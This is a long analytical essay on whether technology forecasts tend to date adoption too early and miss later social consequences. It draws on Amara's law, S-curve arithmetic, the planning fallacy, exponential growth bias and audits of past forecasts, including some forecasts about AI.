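# Forecasts of how fast technologies spread and of what they change: is there a systematic asymmetry?

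## What is claimed about technology forecasts

Technology forecasters try to predict what a machine or technique will be able to do, how soon people will adopt it, and what will change once they do. Governments use these forecasts to plan roads and weapons, and companies use them to decide what to build. Many people who write about the subject think forecasters regularly expect new technologies to spread sooner than they do, and miss or understate how the technologies later change society. If that is right, a reader could improve a forecast without knowing much about the technology, by assuming later adoption and more social change than the forecaster predicted.

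People who hold this opinion usually cite Amara's law, which is that people "tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run" but expect too little of it in the long run. Roy Amara (1925–2007) was an American engineer and for many years president of the Institute for the Future, a non-profit research group that helps companies and governments think about the long term.

### Where the saying came from

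It is unclear when Amara first said this. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* puts the year 1978 beside the sentence but cites no source. Boing Boing's obituary, *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), opens with the sentence but gives no date for it. Amara's career allows for a wide range of dates, since he worked on computing and decision analysis at the Stanford Research Institute for 18 years from 1952 and took over the Institute for the Future in 1970. The science writer Matt Ridley's newspaper column *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* reported that Amara's colleagues place the remark some time in the 1960s or 1970s. Ridley relied mainly on Paul Saffo, a forecaster who worked under Amara from 1984. Saffo guessed that the remark first appeared in some report from those decades, and was certain that he had copied the idea into his own research journals in the mid-1980s.

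Other people named Amara's law, and Amara was never comfortable with the name. It was in use by June 2001, when Richard Dalton of the Institute for the Future wrote an email to correct a newsletter that had credited the remark to Saffo. Dalton added that his colleagues disagreed about the exact wording. Atkins (2001), in *Amara's law*, reposted the correction to a mailing list.

Similar sentences are older. J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist and early theorist of computer networks, wrote in *Libraries of the Future* (1965) that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. He called this "a modern maxim", so he was probably repeating an existing saying. Bill Gates's version, in the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, compared two years with ten, according to the quotation collection WIST (2023). Saffo thought that vaguer versions went back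 to the early 1900s.

These versions differ slightly, since Licklider's is about how much people get done, Gates's about events in general, and Amara's about the effect of a technology. Amara's law is also hard to refute because, unlike Licklider and Gates, he didn't specify a number of years. If a technology disappoints after ten years, a defender can call that the short run, and if it still disappoints after thirty, the defender can reply that the long run has yet to begin. Ridley proposed his own time spans, suggesting that we expect too much of an innovation over its first ten years, too little over its first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen.

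None of these claims is based on a count of forecasts. Saffo told Ridley that Amara saw his law as an observation and a heuristic, something he took to be obvious. Ridley supports the law with a series of cases, including the human genome. When scientists released a first draft of the sequence in 2000, Bill Clinton said it was conceivable that our children's children would know cancer only as a constellation. Ten years later, genomics had produced little of medical use and critics were calling it hype. Gene therapy and gene editing then began to make progress. The case fits the law well, but Ridley chose it knowing the outcome, and cases chosen that way cannot show how often the pattern fails, however many there are. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) found that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting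 works are purely anecdotal.

### One quantity at two horizons, or two quantities

Amara's law is about one quantity, a technology's effect, at two horizons. It holds if a forecaster overestimates the effect at short horizons and underestimates it at long ones. The expected and actual effects are then equal at some horizon in between, and Ridley's fifteen years is a guess at that horizon.

The opinion that forecasters expect technologies too soon and their consequences to be too small combines two claims. The speed claim is that forecasts put adoption too early. The consequence claim is that forecasts miss or understate later effects on society. Neither claim specifies a time horizon. Forecasters might put adoption too early as readily in fifty-year forecasts as in five-year ones, and they might overlook a social effect that appears in the first year.

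Either claim can hold without the other. A forecaster might date the spread of a technology exactly but fail to see what it would do to family life, or expect it twenty years too soon but describe its consequences well. Amara's law can also hold while the speed claim fails. For example, a forecaster who gets the adoption date right but assumes that every new user will benefit in full from the first day will overestimate the short-run effect.

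Isaac Asimov predicted that by 2014 there would be moon colonies and large solar power stations in the desert. The colonies do not exist, and the power stations were slow to come. A Scientific American article reviewing his predictions concluded that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than people expect, which is the speed claim in its simplest form. Asimov also predicted a worldwide propaganda drive for birth control in response to overpopulation, but opposition to contraception remained strong, so in that case he forecast too much social change.

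Commentators often treat the two claims as one. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a 2026 column by the economist Shane Greenstein, is a careful example. Greenstein attributes the short-run error to friction: a product that works in the laboratory must get through procurement, compatibility checks, training and the resistance of people with settled routines. He attributes the long-run error to accumulation, as thousands of firms and users experiment and build on one another's results. His main example is digital music. MP3 compression solved the engineering problem, but the licences and payment systems for selling music online did not yet exist, and the industry took two more decades to reorganise around streaming. He argues that both errors arise because technologists attend to the technology and neglect the economic system it enters.

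If Greenstein is right, the same people should make both errors, which a researcher could check. But he also holds that the long-run consequences "cannot be forecast", because the knowledge needed to foresee them did not exist in any one place. A forecaster who says nothing about the unforeseeable has made no mistake of judgement, so it is odd to call the silence a bias. It would also be hard to correct for, because one could widen the range of outcomes but would not know in which direction to move the forecast.

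### The terms, with the motor car as the example

*Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution* (O'Toole, 2025) traces the history of the consequence claim, much of which involves science fiction and the car. Asimov wrote in 1953 that predicting the automobile in 1880 was easy but that it was "very hard to predict a traffic problem". Robert Heinlein wrote in 1966 that many people had foreseen the success of the horseless carriage, but that he knew of no writer who had foreseen its effect on American courtship. In 1972 the editor Gardner Dozois argued that most science fiction can predict the car, some can predict the drive-in cinema, and almost none can predict the drive-in's effect on teenagers' sexual behaviour. These are the impressions of well-read men, none of whom reported a systematic search through old forecasts. But the three men distinguished different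 things a forecast may be about, and those things need separate names.

Capability is what a technology can do in tests or demonstrations, whether or not anyone uses it. A 1960s car could travel at 100 miles an hour or more, but a 1969 article, which the Federal Highway Administration later revisited, gave an average speed closer to 10 on clogged city streets.

Adoption is the share of people, households or firms that use a technology at a given date. Intensity of use is how much they use it, and for what share of their activities. A family that drives only on Sundays and a family that drives to work, school and the shops count equally towards adoption, though the second may drive ten times as far. Diffusion is the process by which both adoption and intensity grow, usually slowly at first, then fast, then hardly at all, along an S-shaped curve.

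A direct effect is a change that follows from using the technology for its intended purpose. The most obvious direct effect of the car is quicker journeys. Direct effects can also be harmful, such as the crashes that kill over a million people a year. A second-order effect comes from how people, firms or governments respond to the direct effects. Because journeys are quicker, workers live further from their jobs, and builders put up suburbs for them. Shops then move to where the customers and the cheap land are. Evans, in *Cars and second order consequences*, describes the large out-of-town store as a bet on land costs, transport costs and people's willingness to drive and park, and repeats a saying that mass car ownership was easy to predict but Wal-Mart was hard. Commuters fill the roads, governments add lanes, and the new lanes attract more drivers, so congestion may return to its earlier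 level.

Effects far along such a chain have many causes besides the car. Railways and trams, for example, had already carried people out to suburbs, and cheap mortgages helped the suburbs grow. The further along the chain an effect is, the less certain it is that someone making forecasts about the car should have foreseen its full extent.

Artificial intelligence shows why capability should be kept separate from the other terms. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated it most. This is the opposite of the error described in the speed claim, but it concerns capability, which the speed claim does not cover. Moll and Imas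 (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that capabilities have exploded but still expect the effect on the economy to come with "long and variable lags". They think growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable expectation. Both pieces could be right, because capability can advance quickly well before it has much effect on growth.

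### A late date and a missing consequence

A forecast with a date in it can be wrong by a number of years. The signed timing error is the actual date minus the forecast date:

signed timing error = actual year − forecast year

Suppose that someone in 1900 predicts that half of a country's households will own a car by 1920. If the country reaches that level in 1930, the error is +10 years, and if it does so in 1915, the error is −5. A forecaster with errors of +10 and −10 is inaccurate but not biased in either direction. The speed claim implies that, over many forecasts of adoption, the errors should be positive on the whole. Todd found that what the leaders of AI companies said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months, which is an error of between zero and +1 year.

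*How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) measures forecast errors in other units, as gaps between the predicted and realised rates of improvement. At longer horizons, these errors lean slightly positive, which again means that progress was slower than predicted.

A forecast's timing error cannot be measured exactly until the event happens. Asimov's forecast of moon colonies, for example, was still unrealised in 2026, so its error is at least +12 years. Averaging only over events that have occurred leaves out the worst delays and makes forecasters look less hasty than they were. Including the unrealised forecasts at their minimum error still understates the delay. Some of the events will never happen, and those forecasts were wrong about whether the event would occur as well as when.

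A missed consequence cannot be measured by subtracting the forecast from the outcome, because no forecast was made. A writer in 1900 who did not mention out-of-town superstores made no statement about them. The omission can be measured only in hindsight, when someone selects superstores from everything that has happened since, attributes them to the car, and decides how much they matter. Whether the omission made the forecast too gloomy or too cheerful also depends on how one weighs the good and bad effects. Suburbs, for example, gave many families a garden but also a long drive to work.

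Read literally, the claim that forecasts miss a technology's consequences is almost empty, because any technology has countless consequences and every forecast omits nearly all of them. Two narrower versions can be tested. The first is that forecasters underestimate effects they do mention, such as congestion, and here the size and direction of the error can be measured. The second is that forecasters overlook the effects that turn out to matter most more often than they predict important effects that never occur. Testing this second version requires collecting false alarms as carefully as omissions, even though false alarms are easy to forget.

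### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Collections of old forecasts that have been checked against what happened are the most direct test of the speed claim, because they can show how far, and in which direction, many forecasts missed. They contain few long-range forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, found that most technology forecasts look only three to five years ahead and that assessments of long-term accuracy are "almost non-existent". Muehlhauser found that many of the old long-range forecasts are too vague to judge, and that the information needed to check even a precise one may be hard to find. Many audits also report only a success rate. If a fifth of a set of forecasts came true on time, the rest may have been late, early or wrong altogether, and the dates are needed to distinguish these cases.

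Histories of single technologies, such as electricity or the mobile phone, provide better evidence about consequences, because a historian can trace how adoption changed factory layouts or family habits and can read what people at the time expected. But there are few such cases, and historians write mostly about technologies that succeeded. Inventions that failed had no large social effects to overlook, so these histories will tend to support the claim that people overlook such effects, whether or not it holds for inventions in general.

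Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by testing whether people misjudge a curve that starts slowly and then steepens. They don't establish whether professional forecasters make the same mistake with real technologies over the time spans they actually forecast.

In forecasting tournaments, participants give numerical answers to questions whose wording and closing date the organisers set beforehand. This avoids most problems with vagueness and hindsight. Tournaments are nearly useless for finding omissions, because they can only score questions that somebody thought to ask, and most of those questions close within a few years.

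Forecasts of AI adoption made in 2022 or 2023 can already be checked against surveys of how many people use AI, how often, and with what results. The surveys reveal much less about second-order effects, which have hardly had time to appear. Moll and Imas's estimate of economic growth, for example, cannot be checked until the late 2030s.

Applying any of these findings to a new forecast requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how far off the forecast is likely to be. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, places AI alongside electricity and the internet. Those are general purpose technologies, which most of the economy uses and whose gains depend on further inventions and on reorganising work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose the view that AI is something like a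 separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Anyone who takes that view has much less reason to treat the record of the dynamo or the car as a guide to what AI will do.

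## Theory and experiments on why the errors might run in opposite directions

Amara's law describes forecasts that are too high at first and too low later. Psychologists and economists have proposed several mechanisms that could produce one half of this pattern or the other, though some of their experiments point the opposite way. The pattern doesn't need a psychological explanation, since a forecaster can produce it by getting the date right and the shape of the curve wrong.

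### A straight line through an S-curve

Suppose a forecaster expects a new household device to spread at a steady rate and to reach every home in 20 years. In year t, the forecast share of homes is

t / 20

Suppose the device actually spreads along a logistic curve, the usual model of an S-curve, so that the share is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.5(t − 10)))

The 10 is the year in which half of homes have the device, and the 0.5 sets how steep the curve is. Growth is proportional to the share of homes with the device multiplied by the share without it. The usual explanation is that people copy their neighbours, so growth is slow at first, when there are few people to copy, and slow at the end, when few people are left to copy them. *Exponential adoption of battery electric cars* (2023) applies the same equation to electric cars. It also applies a simpler exponential equation, which suits the early years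 but has no upper limit.

The forecast and the actual path both reach 50 per cent in year 10, but they differ before and after.

| Year | Forecast share | Actual share | Year the actual share reaches the forecast level | Signed timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 3% | 6.5 | +3.5 |
| 6 | 30% | 12% | 8.3 | +2.3 |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 14 | 70% | 88% | 11.7 | −2.3 |
| 17 | 85% | 97% | 13.5 | −3.5 |

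The forecast is too high in year 3 and too low in year 14, but the timing errors cancel out, so this forecaster has no overall bias about dates. Whether a forecast date is too early or too late depends on the level of adoption in question. Someone who checks only forecasts of early milestones, such as the first 15 per cent of homes, will conclude that forecasters expect adoption too soon, while someone who checks only forecasts of near-universal use will conclude that they expect it too late.

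A hasty forecaster errs differently. If she knows that adoption follows an S-curve but puts the midpoint too early, in year 7, she predicts 12 per cent adoption in year 3 and 97 per cent in year 14, and both forecasts are too high. Her errors fit the claim that forecasters overestimate how fast technologies spread, but not the long-run half of Amara's law.

The calculation shows only that the pattern can arise this way. Most people who talk about the future of a technology never write down a curve, and a remark such as "half of us will have one in ten years" fits both paths above.

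### Effects that grow faster than adoption

Adoption cannot exceed 100 per cent, so in the example the underestimate of adoption disappears by about year 20. If people still underestimate a technology after that, they must be underestimating its effects.

Forecasters can underestimate a technology's effects by assuming that they grow in proportion to adoption when they grow faster. In a town of 100 households, 10 telephones allow 45 pairs of households to talk to each other, and 80 telephones allow 3,160. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of telephones. If an effect grows with the square of adoption, it becomes 64 times as large when adoption rises from 10 to 80 per cent. A forecaster who measures the effect at 10 per cent and multiplies it by eight will be too low by a factor of eight, even if the adoption forecast was perfect.

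The same squared relationship can also make a forecast too high. Suppose a forecaster knows how large the effect will be once everyone has the technology, perhaps from a city where everyone already has it, and scales it down in proportion to adoption. At 10 per cent adoption she expects a tenth of the full effect, but the actual effect is only a hundredth. She therefore overstates the early effect, whereas a forecaster who scaled up in proportion from early evidence would understate the later one.

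Some effects grow more slowly than adoption, because the people who gain most from a technology often buy it first. An isolated farm, for example, may get a telephone before a house next door to the doctor. Later buyers then add less. If the effect grows with the square root of adoption, it grows only 2.8-fold as adoption rises from 10 to 80 per cent, so a forecast that multiplies the early effect by eight is too high.

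Second-order effects may be more likely to follow the steeper path, because firms and governments tend to respond only when enough people have changed their behaviour. A shopkeeper cannot move to the edge of town until most customers have cars. This is plausible, but nobody has counted cases to show that it holds for most second-order effects. The argument also applies only to effects the forecaster has thought of.

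### Why adoption might come late

The best-documented psychological reason people expect things too soon is the planning fallacy, a term Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. It means being confident that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honours thesis at the University of Waterloo when they would submit. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. They also gave a date for "if everything went as poorly as it possibly could", and fewer than half met even that one. The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so they understate the delay, just as an average that ignores unrealised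 forecasts does.

Students who predicted longer times still tended to take longer, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77.

A second experiment covered ordinary tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. Students expected to finish their school tasks in 5.8 days and took 10.7. They expected to finish other tasks in 5.0 days and took 9.2. They were on average 74 per cent sure of meeting their predictions for schoolwork, but finished only 37 per cent of it by the time they had predicted. Some students knew in advance that the researchers would check their accuracy, but this made no difference, so they were probably not just trying to look diligent.

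Buehler and his colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 74 per cent of their remarks concerned how the work would go, and only 7 per cent concerned their past experience. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's explanation that people build a story about the case in front of them and neglect the record of similar cases. The remarks are weak evidence that this neglect causes the error, though, because students who finished on time were not significantly more likely to have mentioned the past. A further experiment provides better support, because the optimistic bias disappeared when the researchers instructed students to connect their past experiences with the new prediction.

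*Backward planning* reviews later studies that found the same underestimation in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks. Large projects often run late too. In 1957 the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it early in 1963, but it opened in 1973, a signed timing error of about +10 years. Such cases are poor evidence for a psychological bias because, as Buehler and colleagues point out, promoters may deliberately quote an early date and a low price to win approval.

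The planning fallacy concerns people's predictions about their own work, whereas most technology forecasters predict what other people will do. When the same researchers asked observers to predict when another person would finish a task, the observers overestimated the time. If this carried over to technology, engineers would predict the launch of their own products too early, and outsiders would predict it too late. But outsiders may simply repeat the engineers' dates, since the engineers know most about the products. Comparing developers' forecasts with those of independent observers would help test whether the planning fallacy makes technology forecasts too early.

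#### Conditions that must all be met

Forecasts can also predict a technology's spread too early even when no one is optimistic about any single step. Greenstein's list of frictions includes procurement, compatibility checks and training, and a new product may have to get through all of them before it can spread.

Suppose that a device needs five things: a low enough price, a network, legal approval, a technical standard and people who can repair it. A forecaster gives year 10 for each, and each date is as likely to be too early as too late. If the five dates are independent, the chance that everything is ready by year 10 is one half to the fifth power, or about 3 per cent. If each date also follows a bell curve around year 10 with a standard deviation of three years, there is an even chance that at least one of the five will still be missing in year 13.4. A forecast of year 10 for the device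 would therefore typically be more than three years too early, even though the forecast for each part was fair.

People also tend to overestimate the chance that a chain of likely steps will succeed. They start from the probability of one step and do not reduce it enough for the others.

The error runs the other way when any one of several routes is enough. A household can get online through any one of a telephone line, a television cable or a mobile network. With five routes and the same spread of dates, the first is typically ready in year 6.6, so a forecast of year 10 is too late. Real conditions are also seldom independent. When a product starts to sell, companies have reason to build the network and train the repairers, which shortens the wait for whatever is still missing. A forecaster therefore has to know whether the missing pieces are all necessary or are substitutes, and people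 may disagree about this for a particular technology.

#### Reorganisation and the productivity J-curve

Economists expect long delays for general purpose technologies in particular, because users must reorganise their work to benefit from them. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained most after they redesigned the factory.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), modelled how adopting a new technology affects productivity statistics. To use the technology well, a firm must write new procedures, retrain staff and redesign its products. These investments have lasting value, but national accounts mostly don't record them as output. In the early years, measured productivity growth is lower than true growth because workers spend time on things that statisticians don't count. Later, those investments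 help the firm produce more of the goods that statisticians do count, so measured growth is higher than true growth. The J-curve is the path of measured productivity, which dips and then climbs.

For example, suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning the work for a year, and output falls from 100 units to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although the firm has only exchanged some output now for a better way of working later. The next year all 100 workers return to production and make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22 per cent, although output per worker is only 10 per cent above where it started.

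Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied their model to the United States. After including intangible investments related to computer hardware and software, they estimated that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) was 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed.

The J-curve supports Amara's law better than it supports the speed claim, because the firm in the example adopted the technology on the first day and only the gain in measured output came late. Part of that delay came from how statisticians measure output. Earlier investment that went uncounted may also partly explain a long-run surge in productivity that surprises people.

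Like Amara's law, the J-curve theory can be used to excuse disappointing results. When a technology has produced no visible gain in productivity, its supporters can say that the economy is in the dip of the J, while its critics can say that the technology isn't very useful. Telling which is right requires independent evidence of how much firms are investing in reorganisation and whether similar investment has paid off before.

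### Why people might overlook effects

Explanations for overlooked consequences rely mostly on experiments about lists. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge the completeness of a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to set out everything that could make a system fail.

The example was a car that won't start. The full tree had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases in which a car failed to start and divided them among the branches. Another group received a tree with three of the branches removed. Anyone who noticed the gap should have put the cases from those branches under "all other problems". If the missing branches accounted for 40 cases in 100, for example, the last branch should have gained 40.

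When causes were left out of a fault tree, people moved far too few failures to the last branch, which covered all other causes. Students were largely insensitive to the omissions. Experienced garage mechanics did better, but they still increased the last branch by only about half as much as they should have. Splitting one branch into two also made people think it more important.

Technology forecasters may make a similar mistake. A forecaster in 1900 might have listed faster journeys, accidents and dust as the likely effects of the car and felt that the list was nearly complete. She would then have allowed too little for effects she had not listed, such as out-of-town stores.

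Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the result. Under the availability explanation, people don't think of causes that they aren't shown. Under the ambiguity explanation, people are unsure where one branch ends and another begins, so someone who doesn't see a battery branch might put dead batteries under the starting system. Under the credibility explanation, people trust the diagram and assume that whoever drew it included every important cause. The availability explanation best fits the consequence claim, because it is the one in which people really have overlooked something. A participant who trusts an expert's diagram is making a fair inference, which is wrong because the experimenter removed part of the diagram.

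#### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results in 1994, called support theory. Its main idea is that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of hypothesis A against hypothesis B is

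support for A / (support for A + support for B)

When someone replaces a general description with a list of specific possibilities, the total support usually rises, because the list brings to mind cases that the general phrase did not. Suppose someone gives "this device will change family life" a support of 3 and "it will not" a support of 7, so that the judged probability of a change is 30 per cent. If the change is then described as an effect on courtship, meals, children's play or the care of old people, and these have supports of 2, 1, 2 and 1, the total is 6. The judged probability rises to 6/13, or 46 per cent, without any new information about the device.

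The course notes *PO 4700* describe an experiment in which Tversky and Koehler asked 196 Stanford undergraduates to estimate the percentage of married couples in the United States with a given number of children. Each student used the last digit of his or her telephone number as the number of children. Because no couple can have two different numbers of children, the average estimates for the digits 0 to 9 should have added up to at most 100 per cent, but they added up to 199 per cent. On average, the students gave too much weight to the one possibility they considered, even though it was chosen arbitrarily by telephone number.

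Support theory predicts that people will give too little weight to effects hidden inside a phrase like "other social changes", which agrees with the consequence claim. But it also predicts that they will give too much weight to effects described in detail. A forecaster who assesses ten specific consequences of a technology one by one may therefore expect too many of them to happen. In the 1970s, when biologists raised the possible dangers of recombinant DNA, the method of joining genes from different organisms, the public debate came to centre on frightening scenarios that were still hypothetical. Because the two predicted errors run in opposite directions, the theory gives no reason to expect that forecasts will understate social change overall.

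### Exponential growth bias

The mechanisms that delay adoption would make forecasts too early. Experiments on exponential growth suggest the opposite error, forecasts that are too late, when something is spreading quickly. A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in each period, and an S-curve nearly does this in its first years. For the household device above, the number of owners grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year until roughly a tenth of homes have one.

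Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria began this line of research in 1975 by showing people the start of a growing series and asking them to continue it. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 per cent of participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) illustrates the error with an index that has the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index will reach 22,026 in 1980 if the pattern continues. Wagenaar and Sagaria had found that most people extrapolate as if the exponent were about a fifth of its true size when they see a table of numbers, and about a twenty-fifth when they see a graph. Someone who uses a fifth of the exponent here would predict about 400 for 1980, which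 is too low by a factor of 55.

This error makes forecasts of when a technology will spread too late. In year 5 the device is in 7.6 per cent of homes, up from 4.7 per cent a year earlier. A forecaster who adds the same gain of about 2.8 percentage points each year will expect it to reach half of homes in year 20. It does so in year 10, so the signed timing error is −10 years. Todd's finding that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of AI progress is what one would expect from this bias, although it concerns capability rather than spread and could have other causes.

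In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) studied the bias using real case counts instead of abstract number series. In March 2020 they asked Americans to guess the total number of coronavirus cases in the country on each of the past five days. The average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and overall participants underestimated growth by 45.7 per cent.

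This is Amara's pattern over five days. It arises as in the first example, because a straight line that crosses a steepening curve is above it on one side of the crossing and below it on the other. But the participants were estimating numbers from the recent past. A forecaster who draws a straight line forward from today's correct figure will guess too low from the start, for as long as growth keeps speeding up. So exponential growth bias can explain why people underestimate a technology that is already spreading, but it does much less to explain early hype.

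#### When the bias shrinks or reverses

The bias depends heavily on how the growth rate is described. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told one group that an epidemic was growing by 26 per cent a day and another that cases doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. The median estimate was 15,000 cases in the first group and 256,000 in the second, while the correct answer was just under a million. At slower growth, with cases doubling every eight days, the second group's median was 15,000, slightly above the correct answer of about 13,000.

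The way a trend is graphed also affects the error. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) found that people underestimated future growth when the vertical axis was linear and overestimated it when the axis was logarithmic, meaning that each step up multiplies the value by the same number. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), which tested 122 people during the pandemic, underestimation was greatest on linear axes and at a more advanced stage of the epidemic. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found that people extrapolate straight-line trends precisely and with little bias, so the difficulty seems to come from the curve.

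Giving people more data points doesn't help them extrapolate exponential growth, as Wagenaar and Timmers showed in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978). Timmers and Wagenaar found that it does help to invert the series so that it falls, like the number of litres of petrol that a dollar buys when prices are rising. About a quarter of the students given falling series extrapolated correctly. Some students were also asked when a falling series would reach a given level, which is the kind of question a technology forecaster faces. The correct answer was always 1980, and even the third-quartile answers were between 1980 and 1982.

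Working through the growth in steps also reduces the error. Lammers and colleagues told participants that coronavirus cases doubled every three days and asked them to estimate the number of cases 15 days later. Participants who first had to estimate the number on days 3, 6, 9 and 12 gave final estimates 173 per cent higher than those given by participants who answered at once.

#### Growth that stops

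The experimenters in these studies usually define the right answer as growth continuing at the same rate. Technology adoption never does this indefinitely, so people who forecast less growth than an exponential trend implies may be relying on the sensible expectation that most things that grow quickly eventually slow down.

The household device shows how a forecaster can go wrong by extrapolating exponential growth too far. If she sees growth of 60 per cent between years 4 and 5 and expects that rate to continue, she will put the halfway point at year 9, only a year too early. But she will also expect every home to have the device between years 10 and 11, when little more than half do. It does not reach 90 per cent of homes until year 14.4.

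Early data are often not enough to determine which curve a technology's growth will follow. Rypdal (2017) examined the claim that past growth in solar and wind power revealed a coming limit, and showed that the global figures for installed capacity gave no rational basis for choosing between an exponential and a logistic curve. A forecaster in that position has to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as the product's cost and the number of people who could use it.

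### What laboratory results cannot show about expert forecasts

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, and the experimenters often prevented them from using the methods that professionals use. Timmers and Wagenaar, for instance, told students not to apply formal mathematics and allowed 30 seconds for each problem. An analyst with a spreadsheet can compound a growth rate correctly, but she still has to choose the rate and decide when it will fall. The experiments provide little evidence about how well she does this.

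Expertise doesn't necessarily remove the errors. The mechanics in the fault-tree study knew cars well and still made them. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier work in which exponential growth bias persisted among people with more mathematical training or relevant experience. Buehler and colleagues cite a study of professional engineers who consistently underestimated how long repairs at power stations would take. Mechanics and engineers learn within days or months whether they were right, but someone who predicts the state of a technology in 20 years may never find out. Technology forecasters could therefore be worse than these experts.

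The time spans are also very different. The thesis students predicted about a month ahead, and the questions in the pandemic studies covered days or weeks. Over decades, recessions, wars, new laws and rival inventions affect adoption, and the experimental task included none of them.

The biases are also hard to combine. The planning fallacy, unmet conditions and slow reorganisation would make forecasts too early, while exponential growth bias would make some of them too late. The experimenters measured each effect separately, in different units and with different people, so their results can't be compared to find which effect dominates in a forecast about a real technology. The strength of each effect probably changes with the stage of adoption. Before a product is on sale, there is no growth to misjudge, and forecasters must rely on developers' plans and guesses about what else has to be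 in place. When millions of people already use it, most of those conditions are met, and the main risk may be assuming that growth will be steady when it is accelerating.

Finally, published forecasts are not a random sample of experts' private beliefs. A company raising money has reason to promise an early date, and a newspaper is more likely to print a striking prediction than a dull one. Published forecasts could therefore be too early even if the average expert's private estimate were accurate. The laboratory experiments paid participants or gave them credit for taking part, and some offered prizes for accuracy, but none reproduced the incentives that companies and newspapers have.

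## Scored collections of forecasts: were the dates too early?

Psychologists and economists have found reasons for forecast dates to be too early and reasons for them to be too late. Learning which error is more common requires collecting old forecasts and checking them against what happened. Researchers have done this since the 1970s, when the historian George Wise scored American predictions from before the Second World War. Two later teams recorded how many years each forecast missed by, and both concluded that forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early. This result would count heavily against the speed claim if it covered all the forecasts, but a timing error can be calculated only for an event that has happened, and many of the forecast events never did.

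### Two audits that found no lean

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored about 300 forecasts for the US Department of Defense. They counted a forecast as a success if its date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the horizon, the number of years between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 about the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003, while a 30-year forecast could be off by up to nine years in either direction.

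By this rule, 38 or 39 per cent of the forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of the longer ones. Forecasters overestimated how long an event would take to happen as often as they underestimated it. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when.

Carie Mullins, who had worked on that study, later did a similar one for Open Philanthropy at the consulting firm Bryce Space and Technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) took forecasts looking at least ten years ahead from 16 documents, all but one published between 1964 and 1990. They included United Nations population projections, NASA's expectations for space technology and the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*. The analysts found 761 forecasts clear enough to check and could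 establish the outcome of 435. They excluded the 12 with the largest errors, and about 36 per cent of the remaining 423 succeeded under the same 30 per cent rule. Mullins again concluded that forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late. The two studies shared an author, a firm and a method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

The success rates depend heavily on which documents the analysts scored. The technology forecasts that Mullins scored succeeded 37 per cent of the time, although all of them looked at least ten years ahead. Fye and colleagues had applied the same rule to forecasts that looked about as far ahead and got 14 per cent. The wording of a forecast matters too. All seven forecasts that Mullins checked from a 1983 report on American farming succeeded, but the report was not explicit about dates. The analysts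 recorded its forecasts with ranges such as 1983 to 2000, and counted a forecast as right if the event happened in any of those years.

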